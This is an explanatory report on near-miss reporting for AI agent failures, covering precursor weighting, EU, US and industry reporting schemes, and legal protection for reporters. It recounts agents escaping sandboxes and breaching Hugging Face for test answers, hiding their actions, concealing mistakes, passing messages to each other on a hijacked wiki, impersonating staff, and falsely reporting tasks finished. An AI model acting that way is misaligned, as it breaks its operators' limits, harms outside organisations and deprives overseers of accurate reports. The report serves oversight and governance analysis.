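Some studies have found that fatal accidents have a different mix of contributing factors from non-fatal ones. Wright describes a 1992 study by Salminen and colleagues of 99 serious workplace accidents in southern Finland, 20 of them fatal. They sorted the contributing factors into 14 types and found that the distribution differed significantly between the fatal and non-fatal accidents. Organisational factors made up 11% of the total in fatal accidents and 7% in non-fatal ones, while work habits made up 11% and 17% respectively.

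Wright points out that the researchers did not test which individual factors differed, and that their "serious" group included cases where a serious accident had only been possible. They also did not study near misses separately. Still, the larger share of organisational factors in fatal accidents fits her own finding about procedures and training. Investigators may look harder at the organisation when someone has died, which would produce the same pattern in both studies.

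Another Finnish study, by Saloniemi and Oksanen in 1998, found that the fatality rate in construction rose when building activity fell. They took this as a sign that fatal accidents have their own causes. But they used accident rates and economic figures, with no information on what caused each accident, so Wright correctly treats their finding as evidence only about ratios.

As a compromise, the safety researcher Andrew Hale expects serious accidents to share causes only with the near misses that could have developed into them, a view Wright discusses at length. Hale found that nearly all the injuries that kept people off work at a Dutch chemical plant happened during activities such as walking around or using the stairs. Those injuries would hardly help anyone foresee an explosion, but a leak that someone stops in time might, because it is an early stage of such an accident.

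Research on blood transfusion errors provides some evidence that they do. Kaplan, Battles and Mercer analysed 371 reported errors in 1998 and graded the near misses by the harm they might have caused. They found no significant difference in causes between near misses and actual events among the more serious events, though they did find one among events with no ill effects. However, their significance threshold of 0.001 was very strict, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

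If Hale is right, a reporting system has to decide which near misses could have been serious. Asking the reporters doesn't work very well. The British railway's confidential system tried this, and reporters rated a third of the incidents as potentially fatal. Wright suggests they may have wanted people to take their reports seriously, or imagined everything going wrong at once.

### How nuclear regulators weigh a near miss

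Nuclear power has a more systematic way to judge how serious a near miss was. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that looks for accident precursors, events that include some of the steps leading to a severe accident. Its analysts start from the safeguards that failed and estimate the chance that the rest would have failed too, damaging the reactor core. They generally count an event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand.

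The method does not depend on near misses and accidents having the same causes in general. Analysts trace how one particular event could have become one particular accident. In simple terms:

**weight of an event = chance that the remaining safeguards fail, given what has already failed**

The same calculation could work for an AI agent. Suppose an agent prepares a command that would permanently delete a customer database, and the company has three safeguards. The agent's login should lack permission to delete the database. If it has permission, a filter should block the command. If the filter misses it, an employee sees a confirmation prompt and can refuse. The chances of failure in this example are invented.

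| Safeguard | Chance that it fails | Event A | Event B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted login | 1 in 10 | Stops the command | Fails |
| Command filter | 1 in 20 | Not needed | Fails |
| Confirmation prompt | 1 in 5 | Not needed | Employee refuses |
| **Weight** | | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 5** |

In event A, the first safeguard worked. An analyst still assumes that it could have failed at its usual rate, so the chance of all three safeguards failing and the database being lost was 1/10 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/1,000. In event B, the first two had already failed, so only the employee's decision prevented the loss, and the chance of losing the database was 1/5. Event B therefore counts as much as 200 events like A, whereas a simple count of near misses would treat them as equal.

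The rules of the AI Incident Database would probably exclude both events, but a confidential reporting system could keep them and use the weights to decide which to investigate first.

The weight depends heavily on how likely the last safeguard is to fail, and most companies probably don't know that. They could estimate it by showing employees harmless test commands that look destructive and counting how many they approve. If employees approved 20 out of 100, the true approval rate would probably be between about 13% and 29%. Employees who suspected a test might also be more careful than usual.

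Safeguards can also fail for the same reason, which makes multiplying their separate failure rates misleading. Suppose the database holds real customer data but has the word "test" in its name. The name might mislead both the filter and the employee. The employee might then approve three in five of the commands that got past the filter, instead of one in five, which would triple the weight of event B. An estimate of the danger based only on the prompt's overall success rate would be far too low.

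Precursor analysis also has a more basic limitation. Analysts can assign a weight to an event only if they can see how it might lead to severe harm. Nuclear engineers have spent decades refining detailed models of how a reactor core can be damaged. An agent can work in many different systems and find routes to harm that nobody has modelled. An event on such a route might get a low weight or none.

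The weights also don't make up for events that nobody reports. American nuclear operators must legally report many kinds of safety failure, so their regulator starts with a much more complete list.

Ortega (2025) proposes a similar idea for AI reporting in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He notes that American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research treat near misses or early signs of harm as incidents. Under his proposal, AI developers would write a structured argument for why a system poses no unacceptable threat to national security, then report any event that weakens a claim in it. If the argument relied on the command filter, event B would count even though no data was lost. The proposal covers only extreme threats, so it would exclude most database deletions, but companies could apply the same test to their own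 safeguards.

### Why a near miss can make people bolder

Even when a near miss has the same causes as a serious accident, people can draw the wrong lesson from it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley found that people who learned of a near miss could become more willing to take the same risk.

In one experiment, participants judged a fictional manager of a spacecraft project who had made questionable decisions. The decisions were the same in every version, but some participants read that the mission had succeeded, others that it had failed, and others that only luck had kept a problem from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and much more highly than the one whose mission had failed.

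In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive on than those who didn't, although both groups had the same estimate of the danger. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that near misses made the same probability of damage feel less risky.

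Taking comfort from a near miss is sometimes reasonable. If nobody knows how reliable a confirmation prompt is, watching employees refuse 40 destructive commands in a row is evidence that it works. But participants in the rover experiment already had an estimate of the danger, so a few lucky escapes gave them little reason to revise it. The decisions were also imaginary, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might react differently.

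The wording of a report can change how people respond. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that near misses encouraged people to take risks when they were seen as disasters that did not happen, but made people more likely to protect themselves when they were seen as disasters that almost happened. This pattern appeared in scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling.

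A report on event B should include which safeguards failed and how likely the last one was to fail too. It could read: "The agent had permission to delete the customer database, and the filter missed the command. Only the employee's refusal prevented permanent loss, and in tests employees approve about one such command in five." From this, a manager could see that the first thing to fix is the login's permission, which it should never have had. If the report read only "The agent proposed an incorrect deletion. The employee declined it and no data was lost," it would be true, but a manager might conclude that the safeguards had worked.

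## Which reporting schemes for AI failures accept near misses?

A company that nearly lost its customer database, as in event B, might have nowhere obvious to report it. As of December 2026, the main AI reporting laws in the United States and the European Union cover serious harm, with one narrow exception in the American state laws. The schemes that accept near misses are mainly voluntary. The US government invites near-miss reports from organisations that train and test advanced agents, and a group of technology companies has proposed an exchange that would collect them more widely.

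Most other countries also seem to lack well-established schemes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

### Laws about harm that has already happened

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those that led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition does not include near misses. For high-risk AI systems, companies must report disruption of critical infrastructure within 2 days, a death within 10 days, and any other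 serious incident within 15 days.

The EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must report "without undue delay", according to the text quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the Act gives no number of days for these reports. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

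California's law, SB 53, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm:

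- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, give the threshold as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.

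The remaining kind requires no harm. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and show a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model in a developer's laboratory secretly disabled its monitoring and an engineer caught it before it caused harm, the developer might have to report this near miss.

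Event B would not qualify, because an agent that proposes a wrong deletion has not deceived anyone, and losing a customer database is usually far from a catastrophe. Almost none of the near misses that people working with agents are likely to see would qualify either.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026). Both take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta found that, as of 30 November, no escape by an AI agent had clearly met the definition. The new laws will therefore make companies report faster but will barely widen the range of events they must report.

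### The Hugging Face breach in California and Brussels

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 shows how high these thresholds are, because it went well beyond a near miss. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off the classifiers that normally block risky hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed computing environment without internet access. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw in a supporting program to reach the internet. The agents then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to their test. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions.

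California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the deception clause could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena analyzed that clause in July. The agents may have deceived OpenAI by trying to pass its test with stolen answers, or they may have used every means available without hiding anything. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was materially increased catastrophic risk, because the breach injured nobody and cost relatively little, far less harm than 50 deaths.

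The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* has since reported that the agent tried to hide its actions. If it was hiding them from OpenAI, the deception condition is easier to meet, but the catastrophic risk condition is no easier to meet.

Arnold and Llerena mainly object that the clause is circular. A company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the event indicates a greater danger, until someone has investigated, but a report is meant to start that investigation. Even a qualifying report would contain little information, since the state laws require only slightly more than the date and a brief summary.

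In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to, because the harm may not have been serious enough. Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidance isn't binding.

The other dispute is about testing. The Act exempts "research, testing and development" of models not yet on the market, but MLex (2026) reports that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future breaches may not be. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply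 during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

Under the official's reading, the Act would cover the Hugging Face case, but not a near miss in which the sandbox held at the last moment, because the model would never have left the test. Developers would then have no duty to report such near misses, even though other developers could learn from them how to build a better sandbox.

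The notification at least led to further questions. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that the AI Office judged the documents from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Anthropic's models had broken into three other organisations during tests. The Commission has not named the recipients of the requests, and by mid-October it had found no violation and imposed no penalty.

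OpenAI has also sent the Commission a report about an event with no demonstrated harm. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to one another. The AI Office therefore receives some reports of events close to near misses, but The Next Web points out that no clear deadline applies when a model misbehaves without concrete consequences. Outside researchers discovered the wiki, so this report did not reveal the event either.

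### SAFE and the flight recorder

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is the proposal that most resembles near-miss reporting in other industries. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, and it still seems to be a draft. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reporting of both security incidents and near misses that emphasises learning over blame.

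Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes a draft scheme under which members would have to report certain near misses. They would also have to report when an AI system accesses or exploits someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information, and when an agent keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Under the draft, "[i]ntent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would have to report such an event even if the agent believed it was in a simulation.

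A member would follow this timetable after an event:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send a confidential report to SAFE | 4 business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days |

Members would also preserve evidence such as prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials and traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did). This would give investigators the material they need, which many existing reports on agents lack.

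SAFE's backers compare it to ASRS, but they confuse ASRS with aviation's system for investigating accidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, in which he said investigators can use data from an aircraft's flight recorder. He likened the recorder to an agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and can log everything the agent does. The Linux Foundation similarly describes ASRS as a system for analysing and responding to flight accidents.

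ASRS does not investigate the accounts it collects, and it passes reports of accidents to the NTSB. Accident investigators use flight recorders, as do airlines in their own monitoring programmes.

The difference affects companies' willingness to take part. A pilot sends ASRS a short account, and NASA soon removes her name. A SAFE member would have to keep detailed evidence of its own failure, notify the organisations affected and often publish a report within a month, without a safe harbour, a legal rule that would shield it from stated consequences. That is closer to cooperating with an accident investigation than to filing a form with NASA. SAFE's design may still be right for agents, because their own accounts of what they did can be false. But ASRS's success in attracting reports is weak evidence that SAFE would attract them too.

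Membership is a more immediate problem. Cybersecurity Dive notes that OpenAI and Anthropic do not belong to the alliance, although their models carried out the summer's best-known breaches. Victims could still report such cases to SAFE, as Hugging Face could have done when it was attacked. But a near miss inside OpenAI's sandbox would have no outside victim to report it.

OpenAI and Anthropic do take part in an older agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes it as an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to or manipulation of models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Some near misses might count as evidence of a flaw, but the agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety. The institute could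 not determine how the companies were using it.

### OpenAI's reports on its own models

OpenAI introduced its own framework in September 2026, after the discovery of the German wiki. Any employee may flag a possible case of misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. The company's safety and alignment teams then investigate and consider whether to publish the case.

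Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* describes three tracks for disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, such as those that affect other organisations, have no fixed timetable. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, so the framework sets no deadline for the kind of event that outsiders most want to hear about quickly.

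The first six reports covered the previous six months. In these cases, models wrote instructions for themselves into summaries of their work, concealed mistakes, uploaded files to the internet so that they could cite them, or shared files between agents without authorisation. The framework does not require a case to have caused harm, so it accepts near misses in practice, although it does not use the term.

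OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual cases and should not be taken as evidence of how often misalignment occurs. The warning is sound for much the same reasons as the FAA's warning about ASRS.

The reports could still help developers find causes. An outside developer who reads that models uploaded files so they could cite them can check whether her own agents do the same. But OpenAI both investigates the cases and chooses which ones she can read, so she has to trust that it does not withhold the most embarrassing ones.

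### What the US government asks for

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while organisations train and test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The practices use the Trump administration's term "super intelligence" for AI.

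The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise either the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. Actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, do not count. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, adds that an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company.

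The agencies separately define a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Because a control incident does not require harm, an event can count as a near miss a step earlier than usual. A July test by Britain's AI Security Institute illustrates the difference. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* recounts how an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no harm.

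That looks like a control incident under the American definition, though most people would call it a near miss. A control near miss might be an agent finding a way out of its sandbox and a monitor stopping it before it escapes. Anyone combining American near-miss counts with counts from elsewhere would first have to reclassify the events.

The practices also include placing canaries, which are decoys that an agent should never be able to reach, and investigating whenever an agent touches one. Operators can then find near misses without relying on someone happening to notice them. The agencies ask organisations to keep tamper-resistant logs, work out the root cause, and share information about incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Existing legal duties to report cyber incidents to CISA still apply.

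The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has made a firmer demand: developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Its statement followed Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it should have been filling in a practice form. The department processed none of them. The task force called disclosure a national security duty, not a voluntary step, but UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* found no mention of how the government would check compliance or punish a failure to report.

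Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process. The task force has so far spoken publicly about breaches, hacks and other incidents, but has not made clear whether near misses will count. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that there was still no federal law that clearly required companies to report when an agent escapes.

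### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Who files | Do near misses count? | Confidentiality | Protection for the filer | Receiving body | Must they report exposure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Not required | Limited: the Commission publicly confirmed OpenAI's wiki report | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | AI Office | No |
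| State laws: California now, New York and Illinois from 2027 | Frontier developers | Only deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | The state knows who filed | No immunity for the company | State bodies; in California, the Office of Emergency Services | No |
| SAFE (draft) | Member organisations | Yes, certain kinds | Confidential at first, then often a public report | No safe harbour | The exchange | None announced |
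| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Participating AI companies | Possibly, as evidence of a flaw | Shared among participants | Unclear | Other participants | Unclear |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's employees | Yes, in practice | OpenAI decides what to publish | None announced | OpenAI's own teams | None announced |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train and test advanced agents | Yes | Unclear | None announced | NIST and the NSA | None announced |
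| White House process | AI developers | Unclear | Unclear | None announced | Still being designed | Unclear |

None of these schemes is known to collect the denominator needed to calculate a rate (last column), which is their greatest weakness for anyone who wants one.

The column on who files also shows that most of the schemes are for companies that build advanced models, but many near misses happen to people who use agents. The developer who stopped an agent from deleting her client's photographs would have no scheme designed for her unless her employer joined SAFE.

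Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that openly available models and agents already in use urgently need independent incident reporting. They write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments. Even a fully effective law about frontier developers could miss most of what those agents do.

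### Should near-miss reports be compulsory?

GovAI wants governments to extend compulsory reporting to near misses, and to events during training, testing and internal use. It argues that existing laws did not bring the recent incidents to light. The public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies that chose to disclose them, companies that the agents had breached, and government evaluators. GovAI also proposes requiring developers to preserve specified data, having independent investigators examine the most serious near misses, and trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports.

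Companies' record of voluntary disclosure gives GovAI some support. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company that discloses voluntarily also invites more scrutiny than a rival that says nothing. Requiring every company to report would reduce that disadvantage.

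A deadline counted from discovery would have made little difference in at least one case, though. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer writes that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October, so most of the delay came before the company knew.

The case for voluntary reporting is that compulsion could make companies less open. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) quotes Laseter, who argues that badly designed rules could discourage voluntary reports and leave both government and industry less informed. SAFE's backers are counting on the existing habit of sharing threat information in cybersecurity. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to submit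 evidence of its own mistakes.

Two reports published in November provide better evidence. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) recounts how Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, for answers that did not exist. They also tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Nobody was harmed and no regulator required a report, but both organisations published detailed accounts. Trajectory's account included its own lapses in oversight, such as a gap when a manager went on medical leave.

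Neely thinks Trajectory was candid partly because it knew Epoch would publish too. That pressure exists only when an outsider has seen the event. In event B, the only witnesses work for the company, so it could stay silent with little risk of anyone finding out.

The main difficulty with compulsory reporting is that a regulator cannot easily punish a company for failing to report an event that only the company knows about. Even American hospitals failed to make most of the required reports, although inspectors could check their patients' records.

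A duty to report could reward companies for not looking for near misses. Suppose two developers each have 100 near misses in a year. One monitors its agents closely and notices 80, while the other notices 10. If both obey the law, the careful developer will look eight times as dangerous. Arnold and Llerena raise a similar concern about risk assessments, which companies may skip or do badly if an assessment triggers a duty to report. They propose minimum requirements for the assessments. A near-miss law would also need minimum standards for monitoring and logging.

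Governments can make reporting compulsory for some events and voluntary for others. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposed such a mixture in March 2024. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which counts near misses as incidents, compares nine safety-critical industries and discusses how thresholds for compulsory reporting can work alongside voluntary channels. Aviation already combines the two, since reporting accidents to the NTSB is compulsory, while ASRS accepts voluntary reports of lesser events from anyone.

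For agents, regulators could reasonably require reports only when an important safeguard fails and severe harm was possible. A sandbox escape is a good candidate because it is fairly easy to define and usually leaves traces that an auditor could check. Refused commands and false claims of finished work are too common and too hard to define for a regulator to require a report on each one.

Arnold and Llerena suggest another option, letting companies file periodic reports that combine many events and omit identifying details. Such a report could include the number of agent runs a company monitored and the near misses it found. Anthropic has shown that a company can produce such figures. After the Hugging Face breach, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

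## Who would report an agent's near miss, and what protection would they need?

Pilots report to ASRS partly because reporting protects them from FAA penalties. Most people who see an agent's near miss have little to fear from a regulator, because usually nobody has broken a regulatory rule. They have more reason to worry about their employer, their customers and anyone who might sue. A waiver of regulatory penalties would therefore do little for them.

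Suppose an employee at a retailer asks an agent to remove a few test orders from a supplier's ordering system. The agent misreads a filter and tries to cancel all 4,000 of the retailer's open orders. The supplier's system accepts at most 50 cancellations at a time, so it rejects the request. The agent then removes the test orders one by one and tells the employee that it has finished.

Several people could know something about this near miss, but probably nobody knows all of it. Sidhu and colleagues make the general point that the signs of an AI failure are scattered among model developers, cloud providers and the companies that build on the models.

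### Who saw the 4,000 orders?

The engineer who runs the retailer's agents can see a near miss most clearly, because she can read the log of what the agent tried to do and knows what permissions it had. She may have granted those permissions herself, so reporting the near miss could mean admitting her own mistake. Her employer could discipline her for the mistake or dismiss her for breaching a confidentiality clause, and the retailer could lose business if the near miss became public. She is the closest equivalent to a pilot or nurse who reports a near miss, and she would need confidentiality and a ban on retaliation.

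The engineer would also need a reason to report. Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that the people who develop, design and deploy AI should have incentives to report near misses, with aviation's system as a guide. A pilot who files a report gets a dated receipt that may help her keep her licence, but the engineer has no licence to protect. A reporting system could mainly offer her useful information about other people's near misses.

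A safety researcher at the laboratory that built the model may be able to find out whether the same mistake is happening at other companies, and may know whether earlier versions of the model made it in training. By reporting a near miss, she risks her job and perhaps legal trouble after she leaves. Digital Watch's *California enacts landmark AI whistleblower law* notes that former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind had complained of exit agreements that silenced criticism. To report safely, she would need a law that overrides such agreements.

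The employee who assigned the task saw only that the agent had finished, so he has nothing to report. Other users see the near miss themselves, like the developer who stopped an agent from deleting her client's photographs. Someone who uses an agent at work may have to keep the details secret, but a private user who reports a near miss usually risks little beyond embarrassment.

Users mostly lack an easy way to report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim note that some developers give users no way to report harm, and that existing forms don't always ask what happened. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report. A report button that attached the agent's log, with the user's consent, would probably help users more than legal protection would. It would also produce many trivial or mistaken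 reports. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) therefore includes a filter for spurious reports in any reporting system.

An outside evaluator may have seen the model make the same kind of mistake in a test before the model's release. Evaluators can repeat a test many times, which nobody at the retailer can safely do with real orders. But they often depend on the developer for access to its models, and a developer that dislikes a report could choose a different evaluator next time. A confidentiality agreement may also stop them from reporting. A standard contract clause could let evaluators report to the receiving body without the developer's permission. The attack on Epoch AI's website during Trajectory Labs' test suggests that evaluators may also need protection for their own errors.

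The supplier saw one rejected request from the retailer's account and can't easily tell whether an agent, a person or an ordinary program sent it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that the companies that run and monitor agents may not see the effects on other people's systems, so the owners of those systems could be the only witnesses. By reporting, these owners risk revealing their own weaknesses, especially if an agent got in. The supplier would lose little by reporting because its limit worked, but it might never think to do so.

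Even inside one company, an agent can be hard to recognise. A reader's comment on Gabriel Accascina's CircleID article *Safe for Whom?* describes an escape by ROME, an agent that a team at Alibaba was training. A cloud firewall caught the suspicious traffic, and the team at first assumed that it was an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent only by matching the firewall's timestamps with the training records. An outside company would not have had the training records.

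Wei and Heim cite American pesticide reporting as an example of gathering such scattered evidence. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and state governments all contribute, because no single group sees both the spraying and the illness. A system for agents could similarly use separate forms for engineers, users and owners of affected systems. But the receiving body would have to match reports of the same event, or it might record the 4,000 orders three times.

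### Five protections

Legal protection for reporters comes in several forms, and each leaves a different gap.

| Protection | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver of penalty | An authority fines the reporter or suspends a licence | A lawsuit or a dismissal |
| Limit on use as evidence | Someone uses the report to prove a case against the reporter | Proof of the same case from logs or witnesses |
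| Legal privilege | Someone suing the company obtains the report or uses it in court | Access to the original logs |
| Exemption from public-records laws | A journalist or competitor gets the report from a public agency | A court order, unless the report is also privileged |
| Ban on retaliation | An employer punishes someone for reporting | In some laws, punishment for the mistake itself |

The European Union's Regulation 376/2014, which covers civil aviation, combines several of these protections. National authorities must not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent violation that they learn of only because someone reported it. This protection is narrower than the ASRS waiver, which can apply even when the FAA finds out in another way. If an authority brings a disciplinary or administrative case, it may not use the report against the reporter or anyone the report mentions.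 Countries may extend this limit to civil and criminal cases but don't have to.

The regulation also forbids employers to penalise reporters, or people named in reports, for what the reports contain. If a similar law covered agents, the retailer could not use its engineer's report, which revealed that she had granted the wrong permissions, as grounds to discipline her. But the regulation leaves civil claims by third parties to national law, so if the supplier's limit had failed and the supplier had lost money, it could still have sued the retailer.

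American hospitals rely more on privilege. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 authorized the country's Patient Safety Organizations, and its protections are in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 299b–22*. An analysis that a hospital prepares for one of these organisations and sends to it is privileged. Patients who sue generally can't obtain it, courts generally can't admit it as evidence, and journalists can't get it through freedom-of-information laws. It can be disclosed in a criminal case, but only after a judge has privately checked that it contains evidence of a crime and that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

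The privilege does not cover patients' medical records or other original records, and a hospital can't make a record privileged by sending a copy to a Patient Safety Organization. The patient can still use the facts in the record. For an AI agent, the equivalent privilege would protect the engineer's account and the company's analysis of what went wrong, but not the log of the agent's actions. This division sensibly encourages candour without hiding the evidence, but it also gives a company a reason to keep fewer logs. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, so the privilege would work better alongside a duty to retain logs.

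A hospital that retaliates against a good-faith reporter can be sued for the reporter's reinstatement and lost pay. But the American law, unlike the European one, bans punishment for the act of reporting rather than punishment based on what the report contains. A nurse whose hospital learned of her mistake from a colleague might therefore struggle to prove that she was fired for reporting it.

Doctors appear to value legal privilege. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% said they would be more likely to report if nobody could obtain the reports in a lawsuit. But such answers are weak evidence of what doctors will do. Privilege also can't encourage staff to report events they haven't recognised, and hospital managers thought most unreported harm went unreported for that reason.

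Courts can also make the privilege less reliable than it looks. *How Courts And Litigants Misunderstand the Patient Safety And Quality Improvement Act* (2024), an article on a law firm's website, argues that Pennsylvania's courts have misapplied the Act. Whether or not that criticism is fair, a hospital deciding whether to write a candid analysis has to consider how a court might rule years later.

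Privilege can also work against the people most likely to report. In *Tinal v Norton Healthcare* (2015), an employee brought a discrimination claim and asked the hospital company for records of errors attributed to her. The company asserted the privilege, and she argued that it did not apply to an employment case. A similar law for AI should at least let an engineer use her own report to defend herself.

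### What SB 53 does for whistleblowers

California has whistleblower rules specific to AI, but they protect very few of the people who might report the 4,000 orders. *SB 53* bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees or using contracts to silence them. An employee can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her or a colleague with authority to investigate. She must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the AI law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

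The researcher in the example would get little from this unless she thought the developer had broken the law. Cancelling a retailer's orders falls far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk. As Digital Watch notes, the law does not give this protection to people who report smaller harms.

She might not qualify for protection even if she reported a larger risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the explicit protection for reporting catastrophic risks covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The retailer's engineer doesn't work for a frontier developer, so the rules don't cover her.

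Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously within the company. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the employee needs only a good-faith belief to make such a report, and the developer must update her every month. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that officers and directors must see the reports and the company's responses at least quarterly, except for anyone accused in the report. Lawrence Lessig, a law professor at Harvard, thinks the good-faith standard would also make outside reporting simpler. An employee may honestly suspect a danger without knowing enough to show that her suspicion is reasonable.

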